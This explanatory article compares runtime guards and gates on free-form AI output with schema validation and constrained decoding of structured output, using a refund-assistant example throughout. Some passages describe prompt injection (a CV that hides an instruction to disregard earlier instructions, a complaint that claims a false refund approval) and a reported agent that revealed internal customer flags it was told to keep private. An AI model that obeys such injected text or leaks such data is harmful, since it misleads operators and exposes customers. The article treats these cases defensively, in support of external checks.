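# Checking free-form AI output at runtime compared with validating structured output

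## What is checked when a language model answers?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, such as a question, an instruction or a document. The continuations are often useful, and companies now build these models into customer service, office software and programming tools. Some outputs go straight to a person, and others go to a second program that acts on them, for instance by sending an email or moving money. In both cases, the operator may want software that checks each output before it arrives and stops the ones that break a rule.

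The reliability of such a check depends largely on the kind of output. *Structured output* must fit a *schema*, a formal description of the fields, types and values a record may have, and an ordinary program can determine with certainty whether a record fits. *Free-form output* is natural-language text with no form fixed in advance, such as a letter to a customer. Whether a letter is false, harmful or indiscreet depends on what the text means or causes, and checks for such *semantic properties* make errors.

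### How one model produces prose, records and tool calls

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026). At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

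Krishnamurthy gives an example with a three-word vocabulary and the opening "The dog chased". The logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, so about one run in three continues with a word other than "cat". A setting called temperature divides the logits before this calculation. The formula gives "cat" a probability of about 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.50 at 2 (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46, apparently arithmetic errors). Sampling is one source of *non-determinism*, meaning that the same request can produce different outputs on different runs.

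This procedure applies to structured output as well as prose. A record in JSON, a common text format that pairs field names with values, is also a string of tokens, and constrained decoding can make it follow a schema by removing, at each step, any token that would violate the schema. The same is true of a *tool call*, a structured request by a model to run a function. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request with a list of available tools, and the model returns a tool call. The application runs the code for that tool and sends back the result, and the model then returns a final answer or more tool calls. One of the guide's examples of what a tool might do is refund a lost order.

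According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits the name of a tool and a JSON object of arguments, and other software carries out the operation. A reply can therefore state that a shop has paid a refund, but only a tool call can trigger the payment, and software can check the call before the payment is made. When developers find themselves writing pattern-matching code to extract a decision from a model's prose, Anthropic advises turning that decision into a tool call, because a call has fixed fields to read.

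### A shop assistant and its four rules

An online shop might use an AI assistant to handle complaints. The assistant writes a reply to the customer, fills in a refund record for the accounts department and calls a tool that pays the money. The shop has four rules. The *format rule* requires the refund record to fit its schema. The *cap rule* requires refunds to one customer to stay under $200 a day. The *closure rule* forbids any payment after a customer's account has closed. The *privacy rule* forbids replies that reveal another customer's personal data.

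Each of these is a *policy*, a rule that forbids certain outputs or actions. For text, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as the set of forbidden strings. A *guard* checks text before delivery. The paper models it as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. Working guards vary. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions runtime controls examine, lists toolkits for scripting checks around a model and dedicated screening models such as Llama Guard. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that uses a language model to classify each reply against lists of expected characteristics and prohibited behaviors before the user sees it.

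A *gate* is a check on a proposed tool call before it runs. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) defines a gate by its inputs, which are the actions the system has already carried out, the action it proposes, and any scores from judges. The gate allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. The history matters under the shop's cap rule because a $60 refund that would be allowed in the morning may be forbidden by the afternoon.

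A *judge* is a model that scores whether an output breaks a policy. A guard or gate then compares the score with a threshold set by the operator to decide whether to block the output. Two kinds of error are possible at any threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of forbidden outputs or actions that a check lets through, and the *false-block rate* is the share of permitted ones that it blocks. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 replies, and 20 of them reveal another customer's information. A guard that blocks 18 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 harmless replies has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%.

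Either error is easy to eliminate alone. Amer and colleagues note that a guard can block everything to avoid missing forbidden output, or pass everything to avoid blocking permitted output. An *exact check* blocks all forbidden output and passes all permitted output, but for some policies no such check can exist.

### What a check at runtime adds

"Runtime" is the period when a system is in use. Before then, developers train a model to predict text and then apply what Krishnamurthy calls alignment training, which uses human feedback to make the model's behavior helpful, honest and safe. Alignment training changes the probabilities of different continuations but reduces none to zero, because softmax assigns every token some positive probability. Testing before release measures the error rate only on the test prompts, and customers will send others. A runtime check examines the actual reply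 or tool call. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents a system for intercepting tool calls and describes it as an external verifier that requires no retraining and catches mistakes a trained model still makes.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such mistake. A refund agent for a simulated shop was instructed to refer certain customers to a supervisor without revealing the internal flags on their profiles. The agent restated this policy correctly in its planning notes, but then told a customer that the referral was due to their profile and explained which risk levels and internal notes disqualify people from a direct refund.

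*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without a gate on their actions, using a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. The gate tested every proposed tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. Agents built on five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. The models were fairly small, at 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, so the count of 33 may not carry over to stronger ones. The result with the gate depends much less on the model, since the gate inspects every call, but it is still narrow in scope. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, called runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of them.

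Another reason for checking at runtime is *prompt injection*, which occurs when a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides an instruction in a CV to disregard earlier instructions and approve the candidate. Databases long had a similar weakness, which developers can prevent with queries that keep commands and data strictly separate. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

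David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent such attacks, and recommends more work on safeguards that limit a system's actions without relying on a language model. In the shop, a customer might write in the complaint form that a manager has already approved a refund of $900. The model may well produce a call for that amount. A gate that adds up the day's refunds will still block the call, because its calculation doesn't use the complaint form.

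### One output, four rules

Suppose a customer, Dana Reyes, reports that a lamp arrived broken. The assistant fills in this record and passes the same customer number and amount to the refund tool:

```json
{"customer_id": "C-1042", "order_id": "A-7731",
 "amount_usd": 60, "reason": "damaged"}
```

Its reply reads: "Sorry about the lamp. We have refunded $60 to your card. The nurse two doors down from you returned the same model on Monday, so we are checking the whole batch."

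Three lines of code are enough for the format, cap and closure rules:

```python
format_ok  = fits_schema(record)
cap_ok     = refunded_today("C-1042") + 60 < 200
closure_ok = account_status("C-1042") == "open"
```

The record has the four required fields, its amount is a number, and its reason is on the permitted list. The shop's ledger shows $120 in earlier refunds to Reyes that day, so the new total is $180, and the account is open. All three tests pass. If Reyes asks for another $30 later that day, the total comes to $210 and the gate blocks the payment. Ray makes the same distinction using a similar example, an assistant that sends email and transfers money. A program can check compliance with a daily transfer cap and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. Enforcing a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires deciding whether a text contains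 such information, and only a fallible judge can do that.

These verdicts depend on trusted records. The code compares numbers correctly, but it cannot detect that C-1042 is the wrong person. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this situation by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code to a set of simulated retail tasks. When the lookup tool returned that customer first, 13 agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations. Two of the newest models, run on fewer tasks, did so in about one in five conversations. In the shop, the same mistake would run the cap and closure tests on the wrong customer's ledger, where they might easily pass.

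A lookup that withheld every account until the user supplied a matching street address eliminated the wrong changes. Agents using it completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had the name. OpenAI similarly advises that when an application already has a value, such as an order number, its code should pass that value directly instead of leaving the model to fill it in. The shop could likewise take the customer number from the login session.

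A program that checks the privacy rule by searching for names, email addresses and phone numbers will pass the reply to Reyes, which contains none. But Reyes probably knows which neighbor is a nurse, and so learns from the reply what that neighbor bought. If the reply had mentioned only "another customer", it would have identified nobody. Whether a reply reveals someone therefore depends on what its reader can infer. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that European data protection law takes a similar approach, where the test is whether someone could reasonably identify a person "directly or indirectly".

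A program can still do some of the checking, such as searching each reply for exact copies of other customers' details. Zhao and colleagues defined leaks in much the same way, as values from the second customer's profile or orders that were not in the requester's own records. They found such values in 93% of the conversations where the lookup returned the wrong customer first. But a search for copies would miss the nurse, and it could block a harmless reply that happens to contain a common surname. Longer lists of patterns help, but *SurrogateShield* (2026), which describes a tool that replaces 22 types of personal data with stand-ins, acknowledges that no finite set of rules can cover everything a reader might infer from context.

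Krčo and colleagues tested how well redaction tools hide people's identities. They generated texts about fictional people with realistic American demographics, ran the texts through the tools, and had a language model, GPT-4.1, try to infer who each person was. A person counted as identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or if the remaining clues fitted fewer than five people. Averaged across tools, 44% of people remained identifiable when the original text stated their details in standard form, and 69% when it used slang or unusual formatting. Where the text only implied personal details, redaction lowered the share only from 32% to 28%. The language models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may redact better, but they may also be better at inferring identities.

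In the same experiment, pattern-based tools needed little computation but tended to remove too much or miss unusual phrasing. Language models were more precise but needed more computation.

| | Program checking structured output | Judge checking free-form output |
|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | Fields, types and values, plus trusted records such as a ledger | The meaning of a text, in light of who will read it |
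| Who decides | Code that applies a written rule | A classifier, a language model or a human reviewer |
| Possible errors | None on the rule as written, if the code and records are correct | Misses and false blocks, in a balance that depends on the threshold |
| Cost | A few comparisons and database lookups | Often another model run for each reply, with added delay and expense |

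## What does a schema guarantee, and how?

JSON Schema is the usual language for describing what a JSON record may contain. It consists of keywords that restrict parts of a record, such as the type of a field, the length of a list or the pattern a string must match. The shop could describe its refund record like this:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "customer_id": {"type": "string"},
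   "order_id":    {"type": "string"},
   "amount_usd":  {"type": "number"},
   "reason":      {"enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong item"]}},
 "required": ["customer_id", "order_id", "amount_usd", "reason"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The `enum` keyword lists the permitted values, and the last line forbids any field that the schema does not name. Software can enforce such a schema by checking the record after the model has written it, or by restricting the model's choice of tokens as it writes.

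### Checking a finished record

Validation after generation is the simpler method. A program parses the text, meaning that it tries to read it as JSON, then compares the result with the schema and rejects the record if either step fails. *The Structured Output Benchmark*, a 2026 test of how well models fill in records, combines the two steps in a formula. Here *r* is the response, *s* is the schema, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not:

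pass(*r*, *s*) = 1[*r* parses as an object or a list] × 1[*r* fits *s*]

The response `{"amount_usd": "sixty"}` parses, so the first factor is 1. The second is 0 because the amount is a string and three required fields are missing. A correct validator checks the shop's format rule exactly, and it works with any model because it needs only the text. But a rejection leaves the shop without a record, so the application has to ask again or proceed another way.

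### Restricting the tokens

Constrained decoding prevents a model from producing an invalid record. The software, usually called an engine, first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which strings are allowed. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a conversion in which the fields of an object become a chain of rules, a list becomes a rule that can repeat, and a choice between types becomes a set of alternatives.

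The engine then takes part in every step of generation. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give the procedure as a loop:

1. The engine updates the state of the grammar with the text so far.
2. It computes a mask, which holds a 1 for each token that may come next and a 0 for every other token.
3. The model computes its logits as usual.
4. The engine removes the tokens marked 0, normally by setting their logits to minus infinity, so that softmax gives them a probability of exactly zero.
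5. The system samples one of the remaining tokens. If it is the token that ends the text, the loop stops. Otherwise the system appends it and returns to step 1.

Step 4 must rule out forbidden tokens completely. Arjmandi (2026) points out in *GRID*, which presents an engine for SQL database queries, that merely lowering the logits of these tokens voids the guarantee. They would keep some small probability, and over enough requests one of them would probably appear.

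The mask in step 2 allows a token if the text could still grow into a valid record after adding it. Arjmandi shows that requiring a complete record at every step would block every first token, because no record is one token long. The engine allows the token that ends the text only once the record is complete.

Suppose the assistant has written Dana Reyes's refund record as far as `"amount_usd": ` and that, for simplicity, the vocabulary has only five tokens:

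| Next token | Logit | Probability without mask | Mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `60` | 2.0 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| `$` | 1.6 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| `"` | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| `6` | 0.5 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 |
| `sixty` | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

A JSON number cannot begin with a dollar sign, a quotation mark or a letter, so the mask removes three of the five tokens. Without the mask, this model would have broken the format about half the time. If the system now draws `60`, the grammar allows another digit, a decimal point or a comma, but not a closing brace, because the record still lacks its reason. Only a digit can follow the decimal point, and only the name of the last field can follow the comma. Once the reason begins with the letter "d", the model can only complete the word "damaged".

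Real vocabularies make the mask harder to compute, because tokens do not line up with the parts of a record. One token may contain the last digit of the amount, the comma and the quotation mark that opens the next field. The engine has to test all the characters in each token against the grammar, and the vocabulary may exceed 100,000 tokens.

### Why randomness does not weaken the guarantee

Before the model samples each token, the mask blocks every token that would make it impossible to complete a valid record. It allows the end token only when the record is complete. Every run that reaches the end token therefore produces a record that fits the schema, whichever allowed tokens the model samples.

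Temperature does not change this. Raising it to 2 in the example lowers the probability of `60` from 0.82 to 0.68 and raises that of `6` to 0.32. The probability of the dollar sign stays at zero, because its logit of minus infinity is still minus infinity when divided by 2. One run may refund $60 and another $6, and both records will fit the schema. The schema would also accept a refund of −$60 or $600, since it requires only a number. Randomness does not affect how validation after generation works either, because the verdict depends only on the text, although a more erratic model will produce more records that fail.

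The argument assumes that the mask is exact and that generation reaches the end token. The second assumption fails when the model reaches its output limit in the middle of a record, leaving a valid beginning that cannot be parsed. When GRID controls the generation loop, it avoids this by tracking how many tokens the shortest valid ending would take and writing that ending when the limit is near. When GRID only supplies masks to another program, it cannot add text, so the output can still be cut off.

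A badly built grammar can also leave the model with no valid next token. In one of Arjmandi's tests, a database had a column called "Official_ratings_(millions)". The column was on the list of permitted names, but the grammar's general rule for names did not allow parentheses, so the model could start the name but not finish it. GRID now checks for such contradictions before generation begins.

### How many real schemas the engines handle

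Engines also differ in how much of JSON Schema they can enforce. Most support only a subset, because some keywords are awkward to apply one token at a time. A case study on the JSON Schema website mentions `uniqueItems`, which requires all the items in a list to be different. To enforce it, an engine has to store every earlier item, and the list can be arbitrarily long.

JSONSchemaBench measures the consequences. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as public code on GitHub, definitions of software functions, and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. They tested four open-source engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the structured output modes of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. The paper defines three measures:

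- *Declared coverage* is the share of schemas that an engine processes without rejecting them or crashing.
- *Empirical coverage* is the share for which the output in the experiment actually fits the schema.
- The *compliance rate* is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. It estimates how far a developer can rely on an engine that has accepted a schema.

The ideal measure would be *true coverage*, the share of schemas for which an engine allows every valid record and no invalid one. Testing cannot establish this, because most schemas permit infinitely many records.

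The set called GitHub Hard contains schemas with 100 to 500 fields. The results on it were as follows, with Gemini left out because it accepted fewer than 1% of the schemas:

| Engine | Declared coverage | Empirical coverage | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |
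| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |

OpenAI rejected 91% of the schemas, and its output complied with all of those it accepted. Guidance produced valid output for far more schemas, but its output was much less certain to comply with a schema it had accepted. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the open-source engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and OpenAI's ran with its own. Engines also failed if they took more than 40 seconds to compile a schema or another 40 to generate the record, which accounts for much of Outlines' poor result. On simpler schemas for function calls, which are closer to the shop's refund record, OpenAI accepted 89% and complied with all of them, and Guidance produced valid output for 96%.

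An engine is *under-constrained* if it allows records that the schema forbids, and *over-constrained* if it blocks records that the schema permits. If the refund schema set a maximum of 200, an under-constrained engine might ignore that keyword and let the model write 900. An over-constrained engine might not allow decimals, so that a refund of $59.99 became $59. A validator at the end would reject the 900 but accept the 59, because 59 fits the schema.

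Geng and colleagues looked for both faults with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of valid and invalid examples. XGrammar failed to compile something in only 3 categories, but it was under-constrained in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 categories and was under-constrained in 1. XGrammar's high acceptance rate thus came partly from accepting keywords it did not enforce. (Several of the paper's authors work at Microsoft, which released Guidance, but anyone can rerun the test suite.)

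### What newer versions achieve

Provider coverage has improved since then. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick ran the same benchmark with later models in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*. On GitHub Hard, OpenAI's structured mode produced valid output for 33.4% of schemas with GPT-5 nano, and Google's for 44.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both reached 97% on the function-call schemas. According to Guidance's project page, OpenAI had switched by May 2025 to llguidance, a redesign of Guidance's core, which let it handle more keywords. Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* that it had added support for numeric limits, recursive references and alternatives between types.

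The same study nonetheless gives reason not to rely on constrained decoding. Over the whole benchmark, the structured modes succeeded on 50.2% of schemas with GPT-5 nano and 77.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers simply asked for a record and validated it afterwards, the first attempts succeeded on 86% and 91%, and retries raised both figures. A validator can apply all of JSON Schema, including rules that link one field to another, which the grammars behind most engines cannot express.

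How much this matters depends on who writes the schema. A company that designs its own four-field record will find out during development if the schema is rejected, and can simplify it once. A company that has to fill in other organizations' schemas may not be able to change them. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that models were trained on a great deal of JSON, and that masks may remain valuable for less familiar formats or when there is no time to retry.

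In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with long documents. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to extract data from 35 PDF files, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured mode. With structured mode, valid records fell from 107 out of 210 to 77. All three providers rejected a 31-field schema for résumés, although the models had produced valid records for it in 26 of 42 attempts when it was only in the prompt. Structured mode did help in some cases, such as research papers, where the share of fields that GPT-5.2 filled in correctly rose from 6% to 51%. Newer models may well be better at writing long records, but that won't help if the provider's software rejects the schema.

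The most detailed recent evidence on the open-source engines comes from a competitor. Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines* compares llguidance 1.6.1 and XGrammar 0.1.32 with dotjson, a product of Picard's company. The test looks for tokens that one engine allows and another blocks. Suppose a field requires a date, the text so far is `"2026`, and one engine allows a slash that another blocks. The test lets the first engine finish the string, perhaps as `"2026/05/26"`, and passes the result to a validator. The validator rejects the string because JSON Schema requires hyphens in dates, so the test counts a false acceptance. If the string had been valid, the test would have counted an error against the engine that blocked the slash.

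Across 5,047 schemas, the results were:

| Engine | Schemas it failed to compile | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |

The totals are large because a single position in a record can produce thousands of disputed tokens, many of which a model would hardly ever choose. The zeros for dotjson also deserve some caution, because the method cannot detect an error that all three engines share, and because Picard's team decided which disagreements to exclude as deliberate design choices, more than three million for each engine. Still, XGrammar's pattern of compiling nearly every schema but leaving some rules unenforced matches what Geng and colleagues found with an older version. *STAGE* (2026) reports that XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 schemas, but this does not establish that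 it enforces every rule in them.

Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. In the 2025 benchmark, Outlines typically took 3 to 8 seconds to compile a schema, while Guidance took about a hundredth of a second or less. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports compiling most of the benchmark's schemas within a millisecond. Computing a mask is also fast. Arjmandi measured medians of 4 to 7 microseconds for GRID and 7 to 15 for llguidance, though unfamiliar parts of a grammar can take GRID several milliseconds. In Geng and colleagues' tests, a model with 8 billion parameters took about 15 milliseconds to generate each token. Guidance reduced that to about 6 on the function-call schemas, because it inserts text such as field names directly when the grammar leaves only one possibility.

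### What the providers promise

A developer who uses a commercial model usually cannot choose the engine and has to rely on the provider's documentation. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that output will fit the schema "in most cases" and lists three exceptions. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response may reach its token limit and break off. A value from an `enum` list may come back with different capitalization, so the shop's "wrong item" could arrive as "wrong Item".

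Refusals and truncated responses carry a marker that the application can test for, but a response with a capitalization error looks like any other successful response. A validator that compares the strings exactly will catch the error. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare such values.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* also lists refusals and token limits, and adds that a content filter may interrupt a record. Refusals appear in a separate field, so an application cannot mistake them for records. Google's *Structured outputs* advises applications to validate values in every case, because a record can follow the schema and still be wrong.

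| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on numbers | None | Minimum, maximum and multiples, except on fine-tuned models | Minimum and maximum |
| Cases the application must handle | Refusals, token limit, capitalization | Refusals, token limit, content filter | Values that fit the schema but are wrong |
| Limits on the schema | 20 strict tools, 24 optional fields, 16 fields with alternative types, 180 seconds to compile | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 `enum` values | No figures, but Google may reject very large or deeply nested schemas |

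Providers limit schema size because they have to compile each schema into a grammar. According to Anthropic, each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, because the engine has to allow for records with and without it. OpenAI avoids this by making every field required, and developers who want an optional field let its value be null. Anthropic stores a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so only the first request with a new schema is noticeably slower. Anthropic's guarantee for tool calls is a separate setting. The shop would have to mark its refund tool as strict, because a schema for the final answer does not apply to the arguments of a tool call.

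OpenAI and Google support numeric limits in a schema, but Anthropic returns an error if a schema contains one, so with a Claude model the shop needs separate code to reject a refund of $900. A grammar can easily express such limits for ordinary decimal numbers, although Lee and colleagues describe them as beyond what a grammar can express. For example, a positive amount under 200 has either one or two digits before the decimal point, or three digits beginning with 1.

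With the other two, a maximum of 200 in the schema would still not enforce the cap rule, because it doesn't account for the $120 that Reyes has already received that day. The application could look up the remaining allowance and write a maximum of 79.99 into the schema for that one request. But if Reyes had two conversations open at once, both might receive that schema, and the shop could pay out $79.99 twice. To prevent this, the shop has to check the ledger when it makes each payment, and process one payment at a time.

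## What can a schema-valid output still get wrong?

A refund record can fit the shop's schema and still be wrong. Suppose the shop has added a `note` field, a string that the accounts department will read. Dana Reyes has asked for a refund on the broken $60 lamp and the cancellation of a second lamp on order. The assistant could fail in four ways without breaking the schema:

| Failure | Example | Why the schema accepts it |
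|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | `"amount_usd": 600` | 600 is a number |
| Missing action | The assistant pays the refund but never cancels the second lamp | The schema describes the refund call only |
| Empty content | `"note": "1. 2. 3."` | Any text is a string |
| Harmful text | A note containing a script that runs in the reader's browser | A script is also a string |

A schema can even force a wrong value. The shop's schema permits three reasons for a refund, and none applies if a customer has simply changed their mind. Constrained decoding still makes the model pick one. The shop can avoid this by adding "other" to the list.

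### How often valid records are wrong

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often models put wrong values into valid records. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the resulting record with an answer that people had written and checked. The texts were Wikipedia passages, documents that software had converted from images, and transcripts of meetings. The table shows the model with the most exact values on each source:

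| Source | Best model | Records that fit the schema | Exact values | Values with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 97% | 83% | 88% |
| Converted documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67% | 84% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 46% |

The gap was especially wide for GPT-5.4. On the Wikipedia passages, 99.97% of its records fitted the schema, but only 49% were correct in every field. In one meeting, the target market for a product was people aged 15 to 35, and a model entered "25 to 35". The format is right and the range is plausible, so only comparing the entry with the transcript would reveal the error.

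The exact scores are harsh because they give no credit for "United States" where the expected answer is "American", and they count items in the wrong order as errors. Partial credit, which is based on the words two answers share, allows for some of these differences. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the same models may do better in ordinary use.

Ferguson and colleagues found a similar gap in their test on PDF files. When the six models produced a valid record, 73% of its fields were correct on average. That figure probably overstates their accuracy, because valid records came mostly from the easier documents. No model produced a valid record for the longest schema, a 369-field one for company financial reports. The models in both studies date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But progress on this task has been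 slow by some measures. GPT-5.4 beat the much older GPT-4.1 by only 1.4 percentage points on the Wikipedia passages.

Enforcing the schema does little to correct values. When Singh and colleagues enforced it for three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of exact values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. In a larger comparison, *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), 22 open models extracted data from 995 messages such as sick-leave notices and support requests. With the schema and an example in the prompt, the models produced 7,791 fully correct records and failed outright 1,597 times. When software also enforced the schema, outright failures fell to 18, but fully correct records fell to 7,646, and wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652.

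Part of that rise occurred because more records were readable and could be checked for errors. But GPT-4o, the comparison model, had almost no outright failures to begin with, and the number of its records with at least one error still rose from 473 to 555.

Tool calls can also be valid but wrong. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested small open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B always wrote valid calls without any constraint, but only about 55% of the calls were correct, and enforcing the schema did not change that figure. Verma also gave the models requests for which no available tool was suitable, and Mistral called one anyway in 54% of cases. In the shop, a model could make the same mistake by issuing a refund to a customer who only asked about opening hours.

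### Do constraints make answers worse?

Some researchers argue that constrained decoding itself causes errors. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems each. The problems covered two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking an object as people swap it, true-or-false logic, and arguments for a calendar tool. Each model answered every problem in five output modes, which gave 15,000 outputs. The main comparison was between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema with room only for the answer:

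| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the schema | 61.5% | 100% |
| Contain the correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Fit the schema and are correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Fit the schema but are wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

An application that accepts only valid records would have lost one percentage point of correct answers, because many of the other correct answers were in malformed JSON. The more serious change, shown in the last row, is that enforcement would have reduced the share of outputs a validator rejected from 38.5% to zero, although nearly nine in ten of the enforced outputs were wrong. The application could have tried again after each rejection.

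The loss of accuracy varied with the task and model. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 32% to 5%, but on true-or-false logic it fell by only 3.5 points. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the schema because it wrote JSON so poorly without one. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B, a larger model outside the main test, fell from 39% to 24%.

A separate test used 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Qwen2.5 1.5B produced valid records every time, whether or not software enforced the schema, but the share with correct arguments fell from 91.5% to 48% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case the user asked for 30 minutes and the record listed 180, which a calendar program would have accepted.

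Chavan (2026) reached a more favorable result in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, which tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including reading a receipt, copying a business card and calling functions. Without constraints, two models wrote receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the prices were then correct. With XGrammar, the average content score of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.77 to 0.99, compared with 0.78 for the 3B version without constraints. With so few tasks, a single one can move the average by 0.07. JSONSchemaBench also reported small gains in accuracy from constraints.

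One task in Chavan's study required a web search and then an email. Qwen3 0.6B called only the search function, with or without constraints, and the schema accepted a list with one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The output still received full marks because the scoring checked only that the required parameters were present.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Many of Chavan's tasks required the model to copy information from the prompt. Most of the problems in *The Constraint Tax* required several steps of reasoning, and a language model does much of its reasoning in the text it writes. A schema that allows only the answer leaves no room for those steps.

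A smaller experiment in *The Constraint Tax* supports this explanation. Four models averaged 27% with the answer-only schema, 37% when the schema also had a field for reasoning, and 41% when they solved the problem freely before putting the answer into a record. But lack of room to reason cannot explain the calendar result, since the model only had to copy the number 30.

It also can't easily explain a result from Verma, who gave three models 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON in the prompt changed accuracy only slightly, and improved it for two of the models. Enforcing a JSON grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

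### How a mask shifts probabilities

Because a mask works one token at a time, it can change which valid record the model is likely to write. Suppose the assistant has reached the `reason` field of Reyes's record, and the prompt has not listed the permitted reasons. The model has a 40% chance of writing "damaged" and a 60% chance of starting with the token "la". After "la", it has a 90% chance of completing "lamp broken" and a 10% chance of completing "late".

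The mask must allow "la", because "late" is a permitted reason. Once the model has written it, the mask blocks every continuation except "late". A validator that rejects invalid records and asks again gives a very different result:

| Reason in the record | One attempt, no mask | Validate and retry | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| damaged | 40% | 87% | 40% |
| late | 6% | 13% | 60% |
| lamp broken | 54% | Rejected | Blocked |

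With retries, the two valid answers keep their original proportions of 40 to 6. With the mask, all the probability of "lamp broken" goes to "late", which means something else. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule: the mask divides the original probability of each valid output by the share of probability on allowed tokens at each step. For "late", that share is 1 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, so its probability rises tenfold, from 6% to 60%. The distortion is large when the model gives little probability to the allowed tokens.

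Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use the same calculation to defend constraints. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *P*(*Y*) the probability that the model writes it without a mask, and *Z*₁ to *Z*ₜ the shares of probability on allowed tokens at each step of writing it. Then:

*P*(*Y* with mask) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ) ≥ *P*(*Y*)

No share can exceed 1, so the division cannot reduce the probability. The proof assumes that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same, and that the mask allows the correct answer. In the lamp example, "damaged" has a 40% chance either way, which is consistent with the proof.

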